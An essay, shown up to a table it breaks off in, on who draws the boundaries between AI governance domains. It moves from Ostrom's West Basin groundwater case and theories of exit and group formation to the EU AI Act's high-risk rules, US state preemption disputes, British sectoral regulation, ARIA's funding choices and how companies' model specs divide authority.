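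More importantly for AI, a boundary can be clear enough to satisfy the principle and still be unfair. In one study quoted by Cox and colleagues, villagers controlled fishing mainly by excluding outsiders. The boundary principle also drew more criticism than any other, mostly for being too rigid. Herding groups in the Sahel, for example, jointly manage overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed. This is a good precedent for fuzzy boundaries, though the groups are neighbours who can expect to deal with each other again.

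### The West Basin

Ostrom's first study of a shared resource, *Public Entrepreneurship* (1965), shows in detail how a boundary can form. Cities, water companies and oil firms on the coast of Los Angeles County pumped from an aquifer called the West Basin. From the early 1930s to 1949, they took out more than twice as much fresh water as flowed in, and seawater seeped into the aquifer. No existing authority's territory matched the basin. William Blomquist, who has studied several Californian basins, explains in Maven's Notebook's *The role of adjudications in groundwater governance and management* (2017) that pumpers often went to court partly to create "a rule-making body that fits the shape of that groundwater basin".

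Two water companies and the city of Torrance filed suit in 1945. The court appointed a state agency as referee and ordered it to define the basin's boundaries. The agency put the eastern boundary along a geological fault. It also recommended adding more pumpers to the case, and the plaintiffs added 340 in 1949. The physical boundary therefore determined who belonged to the negotiating group.

The Dominguez water company, the largest pumper, objected to the boundary, arguing that the West Basin was too closely connected to the Central Basin across the fault for a court to treat it separately. Dow Chemical and a few others agreed. If the court had agreed too, the case would have had to cover the Central Basin as well, and years of work might have been wasted, so the parties took care never to let a judge decide the question. The chairman of their settlement committee later said that Dominguez's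 lawyer knew he could upset everything "on the boundary question alone", but went along because his clients did better that way. When the case came to judgment in 1961, only Dow objected, claiming that its land lay over a separate basin. It dropped the objection after the others gave it seven acre-feet of water a year, out of about 64,000. The boundary's legal description, in WRD's *1961 Adjudicated West Coast Basin Boundary* (2019), begins about 1,300 feet north of a street corner in Windsor Hills.

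Two large pumpers had refused to join an interim agreement that took effect in 1955. The California Water Service Company thought its share was too small, but limited its pumping anyway and signed the final agreement after getting a better deal. The city of Hawthorne kept pumping, and by 1959–60 it was taking over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than its share, which drew salt water towards its neighbours' wells. The 1961 judgment bound Hawthorne although it had never signed, and a state agency monitored everyone's pumping. Hawthorne appealed to the California Court of Appeal in *California Water Service Co. v. Edward Sidebotham & Son* and lost.

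The pumpers started the case and negotiated the shares themselves, but a state agency drew the boundary, and a state court made it binding on people who rejected it. Water still crossed the boundary. Pumpers in the Central Basin increased their use while the West Basin cut back, and by 1961 water was flowing east across the fault in some places. Dominguez had been right that the basins were connected. The local response was a good example of polycentric governance and didn't require redrawing the original line. Voters had created a replenishment district covering both basins in 1959, and a separate court case limited pumping in the Central Basin.

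Success of this kind is uncommon. Ayres, Edwards and Libecap count 31 Californian basins where users defined their rights in court, compared with 105 with weak management plans and 309 where landowners can pump without limit. They find that the costs of agreement rise with the size of the basin. An AI model deployed across dozens of countries resembles a very large basin, but it has no geological fault for an agency to identify as a boundary, and no court can bind all its users.

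### Sorting by exit

People who can't agree on a boundary may be able to leave. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that residents who can move freely among many communities will each choose the one whose taxes and services suit them best. Their choices reveal what they want, so nobody has to add up their preferences. Tiebout assumed that people know what each community offers and that no community's services affect its neighbours.

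In some ways AI fits this theory better than towns do. A family can change its tutoring app without moving house, and a new provider can enter the market faster than anyone can found a town. If some parents want a tutor that discusses religion and others don't, separate apps can satisfy both groups.

Truman Bewley showed in 1981 that Tiebout's conclusion is fragile. He constructed examples where nobody has a reason to move although everyone could be better off, and others where no stable arrangement exists. In a simple case of the first kind, six clinics share a triage specification that costs 12 units a year to verify, so each pays 2. A different specification would be worth 3 units more to every clinic and cost the same to verify. A clinic that switched alone would gain 3 units but pay 10 more, so all six keep a specification they would like to replace. To change this, somebody has to organise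 three clinics to switch together. Each of the three would then pay 4 and come out 1 unit ahead, and the others would want to follow.

Bewley could prove Tiebout's result only under strong assumptions, including that the cost of a public service grows in proportion to the number of people using it. This assumption fails for a safety specification, because writing it and proving that a system meets it costs about the same for one clinic as for fifty.

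### When groups stay together

Hedonic games are a more general way to study which groups form when nobody assigns people to them. Each participant ranks the groups they could belong to and cares only about which one they join. A grouping is core stable if no set of participants would all prefer to leave and form their own group.

Suryapratim Banerjee, Hideo Konishi and Tayfun Sönmez proved in 2001 that a stable grouping exists if every set of participants contains a group that all its members rank above any other group they could form from that set.

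Suppose hospitals A and B each most want to share a specification with the other, C also wants to share one with A, and D has no strong preference. A and B form the first group, and C and D form the second. C would still prefer A, but A has no reason to leave B, so the grouping lasts. The same procedure works for any number of participants: form a group that all its members like best, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

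The condition fails for the three hospital networks that each preferred a different partner, which is why free regrouping there may never settle. It would hold if every group had to split its gains equally, because the group with the largest gain per member would then be every member's first choice. Each network in a pair would get 1.5 units, so neither could gain by switching partners. But the network left out could tempt one of them away by offering it more than half of their joint gains, so somebody would have to enforce the equal split.

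Stability also depends on who controls admission. Suppose an insurer wants to be in whatever group the patients join, but the patients want a group without it. If anyone may join any group, the insurer keeps following and the patients keep leaving. If a group can refuse new members, the patients keep the insurer out and stay where they are. So people need an admission rule before they can form groups freely, and the insurer and the patients would choose different rules.

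A more serious limitation is that participants in a hedonic game care only about their own group. The dialysis patient, however, cares what the grid group decides whether or not she belongs to it. Tiebout made a similar assumption when he ruled out effects on neighbours. Both theories are much more reassuring for uses such as school tutors, where families can mostly ignore each other's choices, than for the power grid, where disputes over boundaries matter most.

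### Boundaries that follow power

The main objection to letting boundaries form by themselves is that the most powerful people will shape them. Leibo and colleagues partly concede this, writing that social arrangements can be stable because people consider them legitimate, but also because of coercion, habit or the self-interest of powerful groups.

Ostrom reports that the West Basin settlement based each party's share on its pumping before October 1949, four years after the case began. Some industrial firms had increased their pumping during those years. Among 35 producers, industrial users' claims were 60% higher with the 1949 date than with a 1945 date, while those of private water companies were only 23% higher. In 1956, the seven largest pumpers sued 63 others who were not part of the original case. By 1963, only twelve of the 63 were still pumping, and the group's total had fallen from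 over 3,000 acre-feet a year to about 300. Limiting newcomers was necessary to protect the aquifer, but the established users decided when the limit took effect.

The Metropolitan Water District, a more powerful body that supplied the region with Colorado River water, also redrew a boundary for its own purposes. It had considerable control over the borders of its member districts, and in 1954 it refused to admit Malibu and Culver City separately and made them join the West Basin's district, together with part of West Hollywood. Voters in West Hollywood opposed this by five to one, but the other areas outvoted them. Metropolitan kept its board from growing and got West Hollywood to pay for water it was already using. According to Ostrom, the change also kept the local district from becoming more than a reseller of Metropolitan's water, because so much of its territory now lay outside the basin.

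Defenders of polycentric governance can reply that overlap gives weaker parties somewhere else to go. Dow got its seven acre-feet because it could have asked the court to reopen the boundary, and the California Water Service Company won concessions by refusing to sign. A single authority might have ignored both. Leibo and colleagues likewise think the greatest danger is that one group, human or AI, gains overwhelming power, and they see many centres of authority as a protection against it.

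I think this reply is a convincing argument against a single boundary-setter for all AI, but it doesn't show that overlap protects everyone. Dow and the water company could afford lawyers and were already parties to the case. West Hollywood's residents also went to court over their annexation, and lost. Overlap also helps less if the authorities all depend on the same supplier. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, favour a polycentric system, but warn that rules based on how people use AI leave the concentration of power further up the supply chain "comparatively underexamined". A hospital, its regulator and a patients' group could have balanced powers over triage software and still all depend on the developer of the underlying model.

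### Leaving a foundation model

Whether exit limits that developer's power depends on what the hospital can actually leave.

| What the hospital does | What it escapes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Buys other triage software built on the same model | The first vendor's rules and prices | The model's guardrails and faults |
| Switches to another developer's model | The first developer's guardrails and future updates | The cost of testing again and retraining staff, and the new developer's guardrails |
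| Runs a published model on its own computers | Dependence on any developer's future decisions | The model's original training, the cost of computers and specialists, and full responsibility for faults |

The first kind of exit is easy and changes the least. The last changes the most, but a small hospital may be unable to afford it. A large hospital chain can also get better terms just by threatening to leave, while a single clinic's threat would hardly matter to the developer.

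A few developers can't offer every combination of guardrails that communities might want. Suppose a specification consists of ten yes-or-no choices, giving 1,024 possible versions. Three developers each fix the same three choices as guardrails and let customers decide the other seven. The guardrails can be set in eight ways, but three developers can offer at most three of these, so at most 384 versions are available. If all three fear the same lawsuits and set the guardrails identically, only 128 remain, and customers can vary the other seven choices but not those three. Company rules about what customers may change can therefore matter more than the number of apps on sale.

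Exit can also weaken the people who stay. Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave and also the most likely to complain effectively. If the best-informed parents move their children to a school with a better AI tutor, the old school receives fewer complaints and has less reason to improve its own.

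Easy exit is sometimes dangerous for other people. A family that leaves a strict tutor for a lenient one mostly affects itself, but a laboratory that leaves a model because the model won't help with dangerous pathogens may put millions of people at risk. That kind of exit is hard to prevent with published models, because anyone with a copy and some expertise can train the guardrails away. Communities that want protection from each other's worst decisions therefore need some guardrails that nobody can opt out of, and people who disagree about where to set those guardrails can't resolve the dispute by each adopting their own.

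## Who sets the boundaries in AI law?

Mandatory guardrails usually come from governments, and several governments have already divided AI into domains. The EU's legislature wrote a list of regulated uses and left companies to work out whether it covers their products. In the United States, Congress, the president and the states are still fighting over who may regulate what. Britain gave most of the job of regulating AI to its existing regulators.

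### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and allow for human oversight. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses the Act lists by area and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

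Several bodies decide whether the duties apply to a given system.

| Question | Who answers it first | Who can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | The provider | A customer who puts it to a high-risk use and so takes on the provider's duties |
| Does the law list that use or product? | The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments | For uses, the Commission, within limits |
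| Is the risk too small to matter? | The provider | National authorities |
| Does the underlying model need rules of its own? | The Parliament and the Council, by setting a threshold | The Commission |

Whether a system is high-risk depends first on its intended purpose. The European Commission defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's own documentation. The same chatbot can therefore be high-risk or not depending on what its maker wrote about it. A hospital that uses an ordinary office chatbot for triage becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer must normally help the hospital with documentation and technical access, but the European Parliament and Council exempted developers who have clearly specified that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer can so stay out of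 the triage domain by adding a sentence to its terms, although makers of general-purpose models still owe some information to firms that build on them.

The next step is to check whether the law lists that purpose. Annex III of the Act covers eight areas. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* lists them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. These roughly divide by sector, but the annex names particular uses within each area. It lists emergency triage under essential services. It also lists a school's AI tutor if the tutor evaluates what pupils have learned, for example to decide what they study next, but probably not if the tutor only answers questions about homework.

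Grid software is on the list only if it is a "safety component", and in 2026 the legislature narrowed that term. Software used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Parliament wanted this change and the Council's draft had nothing like it. A program that balances supply and demand may sound like optimisation, but whether it counts as a safety component also depends on what would happen if it failed, and the provider is the first to judge that.

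AI systems can also be classed as high-risk under product safety rules. According to the European Commission, this applies if the system is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent safety assessment. Triage software can qualify both as a listed use and as a medical device, in which case the provider follows the assessment procedure in the medical device rules.

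Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk even when the use appears in Annex III. To qualify for this exception, the system may only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, look for patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepare for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and predicting how a patient's health will develop probably counts as profiling.

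The provider is then like a court with *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to rule on its own jurisdiction, except that national authorities can overrule it. They can do so only if they know the system exists. The Commission proposed dropping the duty to register such systems in a public database, but Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that both the Council and the Parliament's committees restored a simplified version. The final law keeps it. Providers must also write down their reasoning, which authorities can ask to see.

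Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III or remove them. It may add one only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed. Among other factors, it must consider whether people can realistically opt out, which Steingrüber and Baum's argument about coercion would also make central. The Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, or six if either asks for more time, and either can revoke the Commission's power to make changes. A ninth area would need new legislation. Since the Commission also has the sole right to propose most EU laws, the Parliament and the Council can't easily make it add a domain, though they can stop it from adding one.

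### Models without a purpose

These steps fail for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't say what it is for. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast two traditions. Safety engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it, since the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. AI companies assess what a model could do anywhere, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Carmakers have a way to assess parts without knowing their final use, but McDermid and colleagues found this hard to do even for an electric motor, because engineers have to analyse every arrangement of motors and wheels that a customer might choose.

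The AI Act has separate rules for these models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires the provider to assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The Commission can designate models below this threshold and exempt a model above it if the provider argues convincingly for an exemption. It can also change the threshold, subject to the same vetoes as before. The domain grows without any change to the rule as more models pass the threshold. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 12 models above it in April 2026, and cites a projection of 80 by 2028.

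The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Since the Omnibus, it alone also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model or a sister company's. The AI Office may therefore supervise an AI tutor for schools if the model's developer built it, while a national authority may supervise a very similar tutor that an independent firm built on the same model. The boundary depends on corporate ownership, even though ownership makes little difference to the pupils.

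### Who writes the standards

Classification determines which systems the law regulates, but not how safe they have to be. The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the details to harmonised standards. Once the Commission has accepted these standards, a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards at the Commission's request and is the closest thing the Act has to a negotiating group.

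Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in its report *Bias baked in* (2025). Of these, 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Members take part in drafting, but the formal votes belong to national standards bodies. Groups that represent consumers and workers at European level can comment but not vote. Drafters still have a large influence on what the national bodies vote on, and companies can afford to send staff to years of technical meetings.

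The committee also affected when the law would apply, because the European Parliament and Council gave its late standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and that standards which passed a first vote could skip the final one. According to longform.social, which cited a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the full set might still not be ready before December 2026. Having fewer people draft the standards was a sensible way to save time, but it gave those who remained more power over rules for hospitals, schools and grids.

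Most of these standards apply across all sectors, so they cover matters such as how to run a risk management process and are unlikely to specify how many emergencies a triage system may miss. The Act requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. A public hospital must also list the groups a triage system is likely to affect, but it doesn't have to negotiate with them. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt from that duty, so a grid operator would not have to list the home dialysis patient.

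### The fight over Annex I

The most heated part of the Omnibus negotiations was about products. Annex I has two sections. AI in a Section A product, such as a toy or a medical device, must meet both the AI Act and the product's own safety law. For Section B products, which include cars and aircraft, hardly any of the AI Act applies directly, and the Commission is supposed to work the Act's requirements into each sector's rules over time.

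When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it left the two sections largely in place and, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*, suggested various ways to reduce friction between the laws. The Parliament went much further, voting 569 to 45 on 26 March 2026 for a position that would move every law in Section A to Section B. SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* reports that its stated aim was to prevent overlapping rules.

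National governments disagreed with the Parliament and with each other. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus European Commission confident of agreement* lists Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary as opponents of the move. Germany wanted to move the industrial laws and leave the rest in Section A. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that all regulated products should follow their own sector's framework, and pointed out that the Commission had proposed this for medical devices. The digital rights network EDRi took the opposite view in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), which called the package a vehicle for deregulation and listed the changed relationship with sector laws among its complaints.

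IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* describes how the talks collapsed over Annex I at about 2 a.m. after the 28 April session, even though everyone had already agreed on the new deadlines. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the law took effect on 27 July.

Only the machinery law moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For products still covered by Section A, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where a sector's own law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. It can then lift the matching duties in the AI Act, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. The Parliament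 and the Council can each veto the result.

The compromise settles the boundary for machines and leaves much of the remaining dispute to the Commission. Toymakers and patients' groups can now argue over whether a particular sector rule is "equivalent", which is a narrower question than whether toys or medical devices belong under the AI Act. But the question isn't purely technical, because the AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, while product laws mostly address injuries. Someone will have to decide how far a rule that prevents a machine from crushing a worker's hand can replace one that prevents it from working less well for some workers than for others.

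### States against Washington

In the United States, the argument is about which level of government may regulate AI. Under a doctrine called preemption, when Congress has the constitutional power to regulate something, its laws override conflicting state laws, and it can forbid the states to legislate on the subject at all. Congress has passed no general AI law, and states including California, Colorado, Texas and Utah have partly filled the gap with their own laws.

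In 2025, Republican leaders tried to use a budget bill to keep states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

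The White House also needed Congress, because a president can't repeal a state's law. On 20 March 2026 it published a framework that proposed a boundary between developing AI and using it. States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), but they could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children, decide where data centres go and choose AI tools for their own police and schools.

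The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan used the same boundary in a June draft for the House of Representatives. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating development, but let them keep their rules on deployment and use. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and submit to an independent audit every six months.

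Existing laws can fall on both sides of this boundary. A Texas law requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they are using AI, and prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide. A professor interviewed by the Associated Press for *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) expected a law like the one the White House proposed to remove some parts of the Texas code and leave others. Triage would raise the same difficulty, because a state could have almost the same effect on patients by regulating use or by regulating development. It could require hospitals to buy only software that misses fewer than one emergency in 10,000, or require developers to meet that limit before selling.

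Meanwhile, the administration pressured individual states. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's governor had doubted the Act since he signed it. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

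Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than their draft. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

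As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws, and states can still pass more. If Trahan's version became law, federal rules would set a minimum. A judge would then most likely have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which could be hard if the state required stricter but less frequent audits.

### Britain and the cases that fit no sector

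In 2023 the British government left AI regulation to existing regulators instead of creating a new one. Its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked regulators to apply them within their own areas. Britain still has no equivalent of the AI Act. The boundaries between AI domains are therefore mostly the boundaries between regulators, which Parliament drew for other reasons, often decades ago.

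This works fairly well where a strong regulator already exists. The medicines and devices agency, the MHRA, regulates triage software that counts as a medical device, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, oversees the grid. Both know their sectors, and nobody had to negotiate new boundaries.

No single regulator is responsible for an AI tutor used in schools. Ofsted inspects schools, not software, the data protection regulator covers pupils' personal data, and the education department publishes advice on what AI products for schools should do. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy had only partial regulation or none. Its examples included recruitment, where no regulator monitors practice as a whole, and education, where several regulators share the work unevenly.

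No single body handles the remaining cases. Laws on data protection, discrimination and consumer rights apply to every sector and cover some of them. Four regulators coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but they cover competition, finance, data protection and communications, so a dispute between a hospital and a grid operator would involve health and energy regulators that aren't members. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the most capable general-purpose models but can't order a developer to change one.

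Otherwise ministers and Parliament deal with gaps one at a time. Self-driving cars fitted badly into laws written for human drivers, and the Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 made them a domain with its own rules. More recently, the communications regulator Ofcom explained in 2025 that the Online Safety Act did not cover a chatbot that talks only with its own user, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. Ministers have since promised to close that gap. Filling gaps this way avoids an argument over a complete partition, but people have to wait until a problem is serious enough for a minister to notice it. This approach is also hard to apply to a model that is used in every sector at once.

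### Principles and expected rules

One test of whether people argued on principle is whether they would have kept their position if it had led to different rules. Overall, the evidence suggests they would not have, much as Riker's inheritability claim predicts.

In Europe, the association that speaks for many large technology companies wanted AI in products to be moved from the general AI law to separate sector laws. In America, the companies lobbied for a single national law to replace many state ones. Both positions would reduce the number of rules they have to follow. A company could reply that in both cases it wants a single rulebook for each product, and that it would accept a strict rulebook as readily as a lenient one. Matt Schruers, who heads an American industry association, came close to saying this at a debate in December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead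 on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is a harmonised national approach.

Trahan's floor won't show whether companies mean it, because stricter state laws would survive and the rules would still vary from place to place. A better test would be a federal law that matched the strictest state law and displaced all state laws. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC and has opposed preemption at every step, seems partly open to that. At the same debate, he argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that a common standard could then work. So his objection to federal control depends a good deal on what the federal rules would be.

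Trahan's change of position fits this pattern. She co-wrote a freeze on state laws when Republicans controlled the House and moved to a floor after her party won it. She may have wanted a floor all along and lacked the votes, so the change doesn't make her insincere. But her views on how Washington and the states should divide power can hardly have determined both versions.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, is the clearest exception. He would leave deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety to the states and give Congress the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is close to Olson's principle that a decision should belong to the people who feel its effects. His position sets him against his own party's president and would limit his own legislature. Yet his Utah bill would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, two of the areas that the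 FRONTIER Act reserves for Congress. He justifies state action by Congress's failure to act, which is reasonable, but it shows how easily someone can set aside a principle about who should decide when the right body does nothing.

The European positions are harder to interpret. Germany wanted to move the industrial laws and leave the others, which looks like self-interest because its machinery industry is very large. But there was also a respectable argument for this, since the EU had rewritten its machinery law in 2023 to account for self-learning safety systems, and most other product laws had no such provisions. The final deal is better evidence of motives than anyone's stated reasons. The Parliament and the Council were able to agree to move machinery once the text provided for much the same protection on either side of the boundary. If they had cared most about where the rules were located,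 that would have made little difference.

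## Who sets the boundaries in AI companies and research programmes?

Even where a law divides AI into domains, people outside the legislature still make many decisions. Research funders choose which domains get tools for writing and checking specifications, and AI companies decide what their customers may change in a model. Both act much like the sponsor of an engineering project, because they pay for the work.

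### Which domains ARIA chose

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme set out to build systems of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for work on how society should govern such systems. One of the problems it listed was how people could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks "for a given application domain".

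ARIA had already named energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare as possible domains, and a separate part of the programme was to build applications for specific ones. The call also welcomed work on how such systems should fit into existing democratic and legal institutions, so a team could have proposed to study who draws the boundaries. But ARIA would judge each project by whether it shaped the programme's own systems, and ARIA was choosing the domains for those systems.

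ARIA later changed its choice of applications because frontier AI had advanced faster than the agency expected, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. It cancelled a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems, and in May 2026 it published a new thesis that turned the applications towards cybersecurity. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. ARIA still lists grid balancing and clinical trials among the places where it might demonstrate the tools.

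ARIA's preference for cybersecurity affects which domains come first, although it doesn't set any hospital's triage limit and ARIA gave a sensible reason for the change. If engineers have good tools for proving things about software and poor ones for modelling an emergency department, people will be able to negotiate checkable specifications for software years before they can for triage.

### What the funded research takes as given

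ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* team page introduces the six projects ARIA chose. Their subjects include AI that follows the law, checking a system's safety without exposing private data, and the governance of AI developers. Two deal directly with negotiated specifications. Markus Brill leads one on combining people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on deliberation.

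In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a paper supported by Brill's project, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should accept when its members disagree. Their line separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones, not one domain from another. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones she accepts. A voting rule can then approve all, some or none of them. An option should fail if too few people accept it, if it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

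The protection for minorities works through a veto. Under their basic rule, a set S of the n voters can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer more than a certain share of the options to it:

share of options they all prefer > 1 − |S|/n

Suppose ten people are choosing among four rules for deciding which districts lose power in a shortage. Three of them use dialysis machines at home, and all three rank the same rule last and find it unacceptable. They can block it because they prefer 75% of the options to it, and three people out of ten need to prefer more than 70%. If two energy companies join the group, the threshold rises to 75%, which the three no longer exceed, so they lose their veto. They would also lose it in the original group if somebody removed one of the other rules, because they would then prefer only 67% of the options.

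Dong and colleagues favour a different version, which compares the size of the blocking set with the number of people who accept the option. Under this version, the three patients keep their veto after the companies join, and lose it only if at least twelve people accept the rule. This makes it harder, but not impossible, to dilute a minority by adding members. The paper assumes a fixed set of voters, so its analysis covers how much power three patients should have in a group of ten, but not whether the group should have ten members.

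*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* also had ARIA's support, and one of its authors, Paul Goldberg, belongs to Brill's team. It looks for a mix of options that every stakeholder accepts, such as sending 90% of cases to a capable but riskier model and 10% to a very robust one. A mix can satisfy everybody when no single model would. Sometimes no mix works, for example if one person insists that at least 60% of cases go to the first model and another insists on 60% for the second. The paper recommends changing the menu of options when this happens. That is good advice, but anyone who controls the list of stakeholders could solve the problem more easily by removing either person.

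Bachmann and colleagues, who include another member of Brill's team but had different funding, are the most open about this gap. They write that they "have not specified who exactly the stakeholders are" and list this as an open question. They also assume, for now, that each application of a general-purpose system needs its own "completely independent" authorisation. This in effect treats every use as its own domain, and it leaves out anyone whose wishes for triage depend on what the grid operator does.

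Social choice theorists normally fix the voters in advance, and it is hard to prove much otherwise. Ovadya's project is closer to the practical question of whom to invite. *Adoption*, a page on his foundation's website, states that the foundation designs and coordinates deliberation to define formal safety specifications for advanced AI, but reports no results.

### Who can change a company's rules

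AI companies already use something like a system of domains. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both divide authority among the company, operators and users. An operator (OpenAI says "developer") is a business that builds a product on the model, and a user is anyone who talks to that product. The table describes the Model Spec of December 2025 and the constitution of January 2026.

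| Party | What it may change | What it may not change |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Every rule, including the powers of the other parties | Its duties under the law |
| The operator | The model's tasks, topics and tone, and how much of this users can adjust | The company's fixed rules and some basic protections for users |
| The user | Whatever the operator has left open | Anything the operator or the company has fixed |
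| Other people whom the system affects | Nothing directly | Everything above |

OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, OpenAI can adjust system rules for particular products, and developers and users can change the defaults below those. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. It has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to attack power grids, and otherwise wants the model to treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer. An operator can restrict the model but can't turn it against users. For instance, the model should tell users what it can't help with and refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk, even if the operator objects.

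This arrangement allows a fair amount of local control. A school could have a tutor that avoids certain subjects, while the school next door allows them. But the operator is whoever builds the product. If a hospital buys triage software that a firm built on one of these models, the firm is the operator and the nurses are users. The hospital's managers can influence the settings only through their contract with the firm. The patient is a third party, neither operator nor user. Both companies want their models to avoid harming third parties, but third parties cannot change the settings or give the model instructions.

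Only the company can change the division itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have released their texts into the public domain, so anyone may copy them, but copying them gives no one a say over the companies' own models. Anthropic also decides where its constitution applies, which includes its general-access models but not some specialised ones. OpenAI draws another boundary in its usage policies, which since October 2025 have prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in a list of sensitive areas that includes medicine, education and critical infrastructure. The list resembles Annex III of the EU's AI Act, but OpenAI can change it without legislative approval.

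### Asking the public

Companies have sometimes invited the public to help write these rules. In a talk on the subject, Conitzer (2024) asked "which humans get to provide the feedback or the principles". The organisers of each of the main exercises decided this before anyone took part.

| | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) | OpenAI |
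| Participants | About 1,000 adults in the United States | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| Who chose the questions | The organisers chose the topic and some opening statements; participants added their own | OpenAI |
| What participants did | Voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave | Ranked four answers to each prompt and could mark an answer as unacceptable |
| How the organisers used disagreement | Software sorted people into two opinion groups, and the organisers favoured statements with support in both | OpenAI looked for gaps between people's rankings and its Model Spec |
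| What changed | A research model, and later one principle for a commercial model | Some passages of the Model Spec |

Participants in the 2023 exercise submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software, Polis, groups people who voted alike. It scores each statement by multiplying together each group's share of support (with a small correction for groups that have cast few votes), so a statement needs support in every group to score highly.

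The number of groups can decide which principle wins. Suppose 1,000 people vote on two principles for triage, and the software divides them into groups of 600 and 400.

| Principle | Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Support overall | Score with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
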